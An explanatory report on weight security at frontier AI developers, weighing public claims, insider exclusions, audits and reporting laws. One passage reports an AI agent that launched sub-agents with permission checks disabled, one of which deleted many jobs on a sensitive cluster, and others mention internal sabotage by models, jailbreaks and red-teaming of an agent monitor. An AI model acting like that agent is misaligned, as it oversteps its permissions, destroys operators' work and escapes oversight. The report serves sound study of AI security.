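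Most of the remaining evidence concerns effort and procedure. Under the standard, the expected share of employees working on security was 5% to 10%, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. The company also held several general security certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic didn't name the auditors or publish their findings.

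Anthropic also disclosed that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception might be harmless, such as an old laptop that can't run the approved software, or it might be a weakly protected extra copy of the weights, which RAND warned about.

Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy made the final decision on whether the company had met the standard, and shared it with the board and an outside trust. In the policy, Anthropic also promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A favourable review would therefore not have shown whether a criminal could steal the weights.

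### The change to the insider clause

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk" under ASL-3, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that promise. From that day, it excluded everyone who had access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Anthropic calls these people sophisticated insiders, although the definition is based on their access, regardless of skill.

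Anthropic announced ASL-3 eight days later. Anthropic (2026) lists the change on its policy's web page as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Stein-Perlman presumed that the company had made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard.

The timing fits his explanation, and failing to meet the standard would have had serious consequences. Under the version in force until then, Anthropic would have had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it would have had to delete the weights and stop training models of similar or greater ability until it met the standard. But Anthropic has not said it would have failed, and no outsider has shown that it would.

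Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's list of changes, one for each kind of danger that ASL-3 addresses. The first danger is that many people with basic scientific training could use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to enable this. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they added little to the risk. The second danger comes from models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Here Anthropic mainly worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

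The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but it understates how far one theft could spread. An employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards at once, and Anthropic couldn't undo this the way it can fix a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman raised the related possibility that a sophisticated thief might steal a model and then sell it, publish it or store it badly, so that extremists could get it without breaking in themselves. He said the companies avoid discussing this.

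Anthropic also didn't publish how many employees the new clause excluded. The change would matter much less if it excluded 20 people than if it excluded 500.

### Can a hacker use an insider's access?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Stein-Perlman argue that the exclusion undermines the rest of Anthropic's claim. If Anthropic can't stop a large group of employees from taking the weights, it also can't stop anyone who can take over one of their accounts. Stein-Perlman writes that "many actors can hack an insider by default". ASL-3 explicitly covers many of those actors, including organised cybercrime groups.

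Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered this argument directly, but its two-person rule is a partial answer. Suppose 200 employees can request access to the weights, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing an account to attackers in a given year. The chance that attackers get at least one account is about 63%. If they need two accounts, the chance falls to about 26%, and it falls further if they need to hold both at the same time. (They might also use one stolen account and trick a real colleague into approving the request.)

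A disloyal employee is harder to stop than a hacker with the employee's password. The employee knows which requests look normal, can talk a colleague into approving one, and doesn't need malicious software that the company's monitoring might detect. Anthropic could therefore be much better protected against criminals who hack its staff than against the staff themselves, which is roughly what it promises under ASL-3.

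This defence works only if the two-person rule covers every route to the weights. Many researchers run experiments on servers that load the weights into memory. If someone with a researcher's account can read that memory, requiring two people to open the original file does little to protect the weights. Anthropic has not shown publicly that it has closed such routes.

In October 2024 Anthropic planned a stronger protection, according to its page on the policy's history. Researchers would get tools "without direct access to model weights", much like the restricted interfaces in RAND's SL3 list. A criminal who hacked a researcher would then have no weights to copy. The May 2025 report doesn't mention these tools. Anthropic may still have introduced them, since the report omits many of the new controls, but mentioning them would have been the best available reply to Greenblatt and Stein-Perlman.

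### Does the promise cover the cloud companies?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a different objection in late 2025. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues from the policy's own wording:

1. ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no explicit exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
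2. Claude runs in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and, since shortly before the post, Microsoft, so those buildings hold copies of the weights.
3. An espionage team with a senior executive's support could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs.
4. Keeping weights secret from someone with that much access is extremely difficult, and a competent team could probably extract them.

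Habryka didn't expect this to happen soon. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that Anthropic had promised something it probably wasn't doing.

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change to the insider clause addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said the threat Habryka described was out of scope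 and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

These replies suggested that a cloud company's staff could count as Anthropic's "insiders". Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He thought the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it.

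The disagreement leaves at least three versions of what ASL-3 promises:

| Potential thief | Policy's wording, applied to Anthropic's staff only | Policy's wording, applied to partners' staff too | Exclusion limited to people authorised to access weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic accountant with no access to model servers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An Anthropic researcher who can use the servers but has no permission to access the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
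| An Anthropic engineer with permission to access the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A cloud company's technician who can physically reach the servers | Covered | Excluded | Covered |

Habryka's reading fits the policy's text best, since the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is much broader than permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky's reading would make the promise stronger. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said he was "not sure (even after asking around)" why the company had worded the policy that way, and that he would push for a clearer version. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has kept the promise until they know whom it covers.

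Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the machines but weren't permitted to access the weights would find the weights quite hard to steal. He may be right, because Anthropic requires its partners to match its controls, including protections against insiders. But Anthropic has not published evidence that its partners do this. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report described its computing providers' security as uneven, which somewhat supports Habryka's concern.

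### Anthropic's new policy and its goals for 2027

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy relies more on two kinds of published document: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out what Anthropic plans to do, and regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose. The version that took effect in July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) separates these from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

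The rewrite matters for weight security because the old policy had promised that Anthropic's next standard, ASL-4, would protect its weights against theft by states by the time AI could dramatically speed up AI progress. Stein-Perlman thought that without a plan, this promise was worth little more than "trust us". Habryka had long considered Anthropic's security commitments "unrealistically aggressive".

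Anthropic had already loosened its timetable for ASL-4. In 2023 it promised to define that level before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had announced ASL-3 without fully doing so. A spokesperson told the newsletter that the 2023 policy was outdated, and disputed that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes needed the board's approval and consultation with the outside trust. That process may make careless changes less likely, but Anthropic still changed the insider clause days before relying on it.

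The roadmap's main security goal is now to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic expects these improvements to make its internal systems much harder to attack. In October 2026 it added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres. It also wrote that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". By that reasoning, completing most of the list could still leave an attacker a good way in, depending on which items remain.

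The deadline is also late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks it plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers "as soon as early 2027", up to six months before the deadline. Under the old policy, such progress would probably have required protection against states. Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then, but the roadmap doesn't promise any particular level of security against states.

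Anthropic says the protections for its current models will remain at least as rigorous as they are today, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. This is honest, since nobody can guarantee how well a defence will work against unknown methods. But it means Anthropic is promising to maintain its controls, and it could keep that promise while its weights became easier to steal.

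Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the new policy more broadly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought it left Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether it has. Some of Anthropic's promises about weights may still have legal force, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 that covers how it protects weights, according to its page on voluntary commitments.

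### What the "moonshot" projects produced

The roadmap also gives some idea of how far Anthropic is from resisting the strongest attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic started two "moonshot" research projects. One was a trial version of an extremely secure research environment, cut off from outside networks. The other was a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights.

In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put more people on the ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. SL5 depends on such isolation, so Anthropic came close to admitting that SL5 might come too late.

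By October the company was more optimistic. It reported that it had run its own workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure how much these would reduce productivity, and that it planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on building matching physical security, without which an isolated network gives little protection against someone who can walk in and remove a disk.

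For the second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks the output of its live service and began digitally signing all its internal model traffic. This caught one harmless glitch. The method could in principle make it harder to smuggle weights out disguised as Claude's answers or to tamper with those answers. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the aims of both projects, but no outside assessment of either project seems to be public.

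In the same update, Anthropic announced that it had completed its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule. It based this on an automated system that had found ways past Claude's safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as the best human participants in a bug bounty. This work did not test whether the model's weights could be stolen.

### The controls in the 2026 Risk Reports

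Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on its weights. They are supposed to work together to stop, for example, a criminal who steals an engineer's login token, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI. If the criminal uses the token from an outside computer, Anthropic's systems should reject any sensitive operation because the request comes from an unapproved network. The criminal therefore has to work inside Anthropic's network on an approved device. There, privileged access lapses after an hour unless the employee logs in again, and a second employee has to approve any request for the weights. Other rules block saving the weights to unapproved cloud storage, and limits on outgoing data slow the transfer of anything the criminal manages to copy.

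These defences against outsiders are serious, but the two that resemble SL4 measures do so only partly. Anthropic limits outgoing data, but without dedicated hardware. It describes its list of approved programs as a rule for employees' devices and doesn't mention the servers that hold the weights.

The controls do less to stop an engineer who already has an approved device, an approved location and a reason to use the weights. The main obstacle for that engineer is needing a colleague's approval. In the February report, Anthropic blacked out a note on the approval requirement, citing public safety. The note could describe a serious gap or just a detail that would help attackers.

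Judging by the rud.is summary, the August report lists the same ten controls. Anthropic may have strengthened some of them between the two reports, but the public evidence barely changed.

The August report also gives a more revealing example of how well Anthropic monitors its staff. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared, and it couldn't fully confirm what the agent had been trying to do because it wasn't logging the employee's use of AI. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

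Nobody tried to steal weights in that case, and other systems might have noticed a large file leaving. The incident still suggests that an insider with access to a sensitive cluster could have used AI agents there without leaving a full record. Anthropic's roadmap addresses this gap with a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

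### What outside reviewers have examined

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI models, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or Anthropic. The contents list Anthropic published shows that the report has an appendix on weight security. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is about what the model might do, and reading a description of the defences isn't the same as testing them.

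METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another part of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and that its argument had significant problems with rigour. This is only indirect evidence about weight security, but it is a reason not to accept Anthropic's other conclusions until someone outside the company has checked the reasoning.

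METR came closer to testing security in February and March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, according to rud.is. A similar test of the defenses around the weights, with published results, would be far better evidence of whether Anthropic meets ASL-3 than another list of controls.

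Since April 2026, Anthropic's outside trust has been able to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's page on the policy. The closest thing so far to an outside verdict on the security of Anthropic's weights is the disputed December 2026 rating of at or just below SL3. That is about the rating one would expect for a company that had met ASL-3, with good defences against criminals but a gap in the protection against insiders that RAND's scale requires.

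### OpenAI's unnamed attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, sets a "High" security standard for models that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in summer 2025, it treated both as needing extra protection because they might help people develop biological weapons. It said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Stein-Perlman took this to mean OpenAI thought it met the High standard, but noted that OpenAI never said so explicitly.

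The standard describes sensible security practices but doesn't name the attackers they should stop, so almost no break-in could disprove OpenAI's statement that risks are "sufficiently" low. If OpenAI had instead claimed that its security could stop most lone professional hackers, Hacktron's break-in to its private code in July 2026 would have counted against the claim, at least for code.

Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 in August 2025. The reviews in December 2026 put it at or just below SL3, the same as Anthropic. OpenAI may have improved in between, or the reviewers may have been more generous than Stein-Perlman. The matching ratings also suggest that Anthropic's more detailed claims don't necessarily mean better security.

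The 2025 framework also called for OpenAI to publish a summary of findings from internal and independent security audits. It would help outsiders a great deal if the summary explained which attacks the auditors had tried. OpenAI said it would later write a stricter standard for more dangerous models.

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm what the rival had done, admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2025, and Google DeepMind said its plans might depend on what other companies did. Stein-Perlman expected companies to abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost. The clauses make it easier for them to do so. However, OpenAI's conditions would be hard to meet because companies can't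 see much of each other's security.

### Google DeepMind's modest claim

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. When the company released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it said it had put the recommended SL2 protections in place. It offered no evidence, but Stein-Perlman called the claim "totally credible". He objected that SL2 was too low for a model that might help extremists make biological weapons, because that level isn't meant to stop an organised criminal group.

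The claim probably understates Google's security. A company that says it has met its target has no need to mention protection beyond it, and Dean had thought Google might already be at level 3 in December 2024. Ranking the companies by the levels they claim is therefore misleading. It would put Google DeepMind below xAI, which few security specialists would accept.

Linwei Ding's theft of Google's chip secrets doesn't contradict the claim either. RAND's definition of SL2 doesn't include insider threats, so a company can meet it and still fail to notice an engineer stealing secrets for more than a year.

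In 2025, the highest security level Google DeepMind planned for was SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Stein-Perlman thought companies would need SL5 by then, since a state could steal such a model and use it to catch up. Google DeepMind also presented its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, which would have little benefit if only some developers adopted them.

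### xAI's sweeping claim and Meta's silence

In August 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, this claim goes further than Anthropic's ASL-3 because it makes no exception for employees with access or for the few criminal groups with state-level resources. The claim would put xAI at SL3 or above.

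Stein-Perlman considered the claim "very implausible". He argued that such strong security is unusual for a technology company and that even Google didn't claim to have it. xAI had published nothing to suggest it was ahead of its competitors. On the day it made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations with its chatbot Grok. That leak is weak evidence about the security of its weights, because a company can store conversations and weights differently. The lack of any supporting detail is a better reason for doubt, especially as other companies with much longer records in security have claimed less.

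Meta does not appear to have claimed to have reached any particular tier. It wasn't among the four companies that said in summer 2025 that their models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so it had less need to argue that its weights were safe. Meta has promised to limit access to unreleased weights, but those promises don't specify a security level that outsiders could compare with its actual defences.

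The claims by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the table are from summer 2025 and concern models that the companies have since replaced.

| Company | Claim | Attackers covered | Proof offered | Outside verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It meets ASL-3 | Criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks, and employees without access to systems that process weights | Descriptions of controls, a staffing figure and certifications | Stein-Perlman: adequate if true, but the insider exclusion is "dubious"; Habryka: probably not met, because of the cloud companies |
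| Anthropic, 2026 | It will keep its protections at least as rigorous | Mainly criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | A list of ten controls, partly blacked out | December 2026 reviews: at or just below SL3 |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | It has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | None named | Nothing substantive | Stein-Perlman: slightly above SL2; December 2026 reviews: at or just below SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, August 2025 | It has SL2 protections | Most professional opportunistic attackers, by RAND's definition | None | Stein-Perlman: "totally credible", but too low |
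| xAI, August 2025 | It can prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker | All non-state attackers | None | Stein-Perlman: "very implausible" |
| Meta | Apparently no tier claimed | None named | None | None on a claimed tier |

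## How much can be judged from public information?

Public information can expose weak security but can rarely confirm strong security. A disclosed theft would be strong evidence against a developer, but a year without one is almost no evidence that its weights are secure. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret. Some of the best-known criticisms originated with the same few people. By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules for reporting some incidents to officials, but neither guaranteed that the public would hear about a theft of weights.

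### Why a company can't just show its defences

Brundage and colleagues point out that many details about security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Suppose a company announces that an alarm goes off when any server sends out more than 10 gigabytes a day. A thief could then copy 9 gigabytes a day and have a one-terabyte model in about 111 days without setting off the alarm. If the company says only that it limits outgoing data, the thief learns little, but the public can't tell whether the limit is 10 gigabytes or 10 terabytes.

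Even a company with excellent security "can't just choose to demonstrate its security-level even if it wants to", Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch. A company with poor security can publish the same reassurances. To prove that there is no easy way in, a company would have to let someone check every system that handles the weights, and the next big change to those systems might invalidate the proof. Stein-Perlman thought companies would therefore reasonably worry that their rivals were cutting corners. That worry gives a company less reason to pay for strong security itself, so secrecy may weaken defences.

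Rivals and officials probably know somewhat more than the public does. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and that many developers had voluntary channels to the US government. He also asked for clarity about when information that companies voluntarily give agencies could become public.

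Researchers who ask the companies directly don't necessarily learn much they can publish. For RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch and colleagues prepared questions for people in the industry, including which security levels their company had implemented. The report doesn't appear to give any company's answer. The researchers spoke with relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was just arriving.

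### How much is a year without news worth?

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and a spy has good reason to keep it secret. An outsider can therefore infer little from the lack of a scandal, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose a company with weak security has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, a company with strong security has a 3% chance, and one theft in ten becomes public. The weak company then has a 3% chance of a public theft that year and a 97% chance of none. For the strong company, the chances are 0.3% and 99.7%.

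If an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be weak or strong, then after a quiet year they should put the chance that it is weak at 97 / (97 + 99.7), or 49.3%. This is less than one percentage point below the initial 50%.

The result depends heavily on how many thefts become public:

| Share of thefts that become public | Belief that the company is weak after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
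|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 49.3% | 46.6% |
| 50% | 46.3% | 32.4% |
| 100% | 41.9% | 16.4% |

If every theft of model weights became public, five years without a reported theft would be good evidence of strong security. If only one in ten became public, it would take about 40 such years to lower the estimated probability that security is weak to 25%.

A disclosed theft is far more informative. The weak company is ten times as likely to have one, so a single case would raise the probability that a company is weak from 50% to 91%.

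The same arithmetic applies to the whole industry. If five developers all had weak security for three years, they would suffer four or five thefts in total on average, but there would still be a 63% chance that the public heard of none. The *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft by December 2025 is therefore compatible with several thefts, though it isn't evidence that any took place.

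The example probably makes public information look more useful than it is, because it assumes that both companies are equally likely to notice a theft. A company with poor monitoring probably misses more. If only 5% of the weak company's thefts became public, against 50% of the strong company's, each would have a 1.5% chance of a theft becoming public in a given year. Neither a disclosed theft nor a year without one would then be evidence of which company was more secure, since a disclosure could just mean that the company had good monitoring.

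News of intrusions also arrives late. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messages took more than 14 months to become public, so a low number of reported intrusions in 2026 may partly reflect this delay.

### Counting the same testimony twice

RAND's 2025 report states that former employees of frontier developers "have described a lax approach to safety and security". Its footnote cites only TIME's March 2024 article about Gladstone AI's interviews, so the criticism in Gladstone's report, TIME and RAND comes from one set of interviews. A detail also seems to have changed, since TIME's headline refers to "employees", not former employees.

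Counting these as three sources can make a large difference. Suppose a report of lax security is three times as likely if security is lax as if it isn't. One such report should raise the probability of lax security from 50% to 75%. Three independent reports should raise it to 96%, but three reports based on the same interviews should leave it at about 75%. RAND's repetition of the claim may add a little evidence, because its researchers had done their own interviews and presumably found the claim plausible.

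Other sources in this small field overlap too:

- RAND's warning that competition tempts developers to cut corners on security cites two works that Miles Brundage wrote or co-wrote. Brundage once worked on policy at OpenAI and is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.
- RAND's 2025 report and SaferAI's ratings both draw on the companies' published policies, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's work in its own index.
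- Stein-Perlman is behind AI Lab Watch's scores, its criticism of security plans and the verdicts on the companies' 2025 claims. He attributes some of his views on what strong security would cost to conversations with security people, whom he doesn't name and who may have spoken to other analysts as well.
- The two news summaries of the December 2026 security reviews both draw on the same Financial Times report.

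Because of this overlap, the number of publications that call security weak is a poor guide to how many people have seen the weakness themselves. The overlap doesn't make any of these judgements wrong, and some sources may be separate. Saunders's sworn testimony about OpenAI, for instance, is separate from Gladstone's 2024 interviews, unless Gladstone interviewed him.

### Errors in both directions

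Critics tend to hear about failures. If one company finds 100 flaws in a year and promptly fixes 95, while another finds 10 and fixes five, employees at each company have five flaws left to complain about. A journalist who hears only the complaints can't tell the two companies apart, although the first fixed 95% of the flaws it found and the second fixed only half.

Companies' own accounts tend to overstate their security. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. For example, a company could accurately list ten strong controls without mentioning an old server that none of them covers.

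Age can distort either kind of evidence, since companies fix old flaws and attackers get better tools.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. If a former employee's account suggests SL1 and the company's description suggests SL4, the employee may be right about insiders and the company about outside hackers, in which case an average would be wrong about both.

### What better evidence would look like

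| Kind of evidence | What a good result would establish | What seems to be public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance certificate | General security controls were in place when the assessor looked | Several certificates, including Anthropic's |
| Audit with a published scope | Named protections covered named systems on a certain date | No such audit of weight security |
| Private red team | Skilled professionals failed to reach the weights in the time they had | No results for weights |
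| Government red team | A team using a state's methods failed to reach the weights | No test of a frontier developer's weights |
| Confidential review with a public verdict | An expert who saw the secret details agreed with the company | No such verdict on weights |
| Incident reports | The company noticed a particular breach | Few details, because the reports go to officials |

**Certificates.** General security standards leave out much of what protects weights. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. Several critical measures had no explicit standard, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights and having assessors regularly try to steal the weights. So a company could earn a general certificate without anyone checking for either measure.

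Who does the checking also matters, and Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-assessment alone is not enough. The US Defense Department once let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found companies that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The health department's first proactive audits of compliance with medical privacy rules also found widespread failures.

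Outside checks can fail as well, even in industries much older than AI. Companies that handle payment cards have to pass automated scans for weaknesses. Researchers who tested the scanners found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious holes had received certificates. Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which of the systems they studied produced the best security, because too little public data existed on how secure the regulated companies were.

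A company that says it passed an independent security audit could be referring to an audit of its payroll system, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance and reasoning. The public might get a redacted version, while the board and sometimes regulators get the full one. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for all frontier developers and, soon, the second level for the most advanced. At the second level, auditors would see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

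The lowest level would change little at the leading companies because it resembles the outside evaluations they already use, according to Fortune (2026). In late 2025, most of those evaluators had only the access a customer has, which does not help them find out who can copy the weights. A 2025 report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leaves out broader auditing practices and regulatory compliance checks.

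Auditors also need to be independent. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor who specialises in them would be in just that position. Their own paper illustrates how small the field is. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level, and three of its many co-authors work at METR. (The paper notes that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.)

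Outsiders could learn as much from one published red-team test as from decades without a publicly known theft. Suppose a skilled red team reaches the weights 70% of the time at a company with weak security and 10% of the time at one with strong security. If the team fails, an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the company's security was weak should lower that to 25%. If one theft in ten becomes public, it would take 40 years without a publicly known theft to justify the same change.

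But this works only if the company has to publish the result, good or bad. Suppose it can commission five independent tests and publish just one that went well. A weak company then has an 83% chance of getting at least one good result, so the announcement should lower our belief that the company is weak only to about 45%. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can in practice influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use internal information. For a result to be convincing, the company would have to announce the test and its rules in advance and let the testers publish the outcome.

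Government red teams could test defences against stronger attackers. Some use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian methods. They can also test for longer than private teams, whose engagements typically last two to three months. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, spent nearly 200 days over eight months testing one federal agency. If such a team failed to reach a developer's weights, that would be some of the best available evidence about SL4, although a foreign service might know techniques that the team didn't.

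Mitch and colleagues recommend offering these tests to AI developers, but they expect difficulties. The government teams are short of staff, and CISA's team lost people in early 2025. Companies may also fear that a government team will see trade secrets or find weaknesses that lead to more regulation. The researchers suggest starting with joint exercises in which the government team works openly with the company's defenders. These exercises would build trust and help fix flaws, but provide weaker evidence of security because the defenders would know an attack was coming.

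**Confidential reviews.** An expert could examine the secret details and publish only a verdict. One RAND proposal is for an industry body that would arrange outside audits and list certified companies in a public register. Outsiders would learn whether a company had passed without learning how its alarms work. However, membership would be voluntary, so the body might set lenient standards to attract companies.

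The reviews reported in December 2026 are a poor substitute because the public knows about them only from a newspaper. If they had had an agreed scope and a published method, readers could have judged how much Anthropic's objection about access mattered.

### What companies have to report

Brundage and colleagues sort the dangers that audits should cover into four categories. They found that only one, information security, which includes the theft of weights, is fully included in company policies, the new California and New York laws, and the EU's code of practice. Outsiders still learn little about it, because most of what companies must report goes to officials.

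California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the kind of redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

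The law's duty to report incidents is narrow. Unauthorised copying of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a company that discovers its weights were stolen doesn't have to report the theft under that clause unless somebody is hurt. A company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, without company names.

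An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes capable models trained with fewer.

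The European rules are stricter about theft. *Recital 115* of the EU's AI Act includes model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers that a developer's cybersecurity should address. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the act. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter.

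AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that signatories must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders. OpenAI's own framework never set such a goal. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A company that follows the code therefore has to consider the people Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 promise, although it could still decide that it can't stop them all.

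Companies send their full reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and publish summaries only "as necessary". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information or access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Officials may therefore already know which attackers each signatory claims it can stop. Publishing those claims would give thieves little useful information and would let outsiders compare the companies.

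The public could hear nothing about a theft of model weights even if the company had to report it to regulators. If a criminal copied a model's weights, the company found out three months later, and nobody had been hurt, California would not require the company to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP, and a theft of weights would very probably count as one. The company would then have to send an update every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that includes its causes, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules.

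A law requiring companies to publish every theft they notice would have a limited effect, because companies can't report thefts they haven't noticed. If companies notice 20% of thefts and half of those now become public, the public learns of one theft in ten, the rate used earlier. The law would double that rate to one in five. A year with no reported thefts would then lower the belief that a company's security is weak from 50% to 48.6%, instead of to 49.3%. To learn much more from the absence of reports, outsiders would also need evidence that the company can detect thefts, which would require a test.
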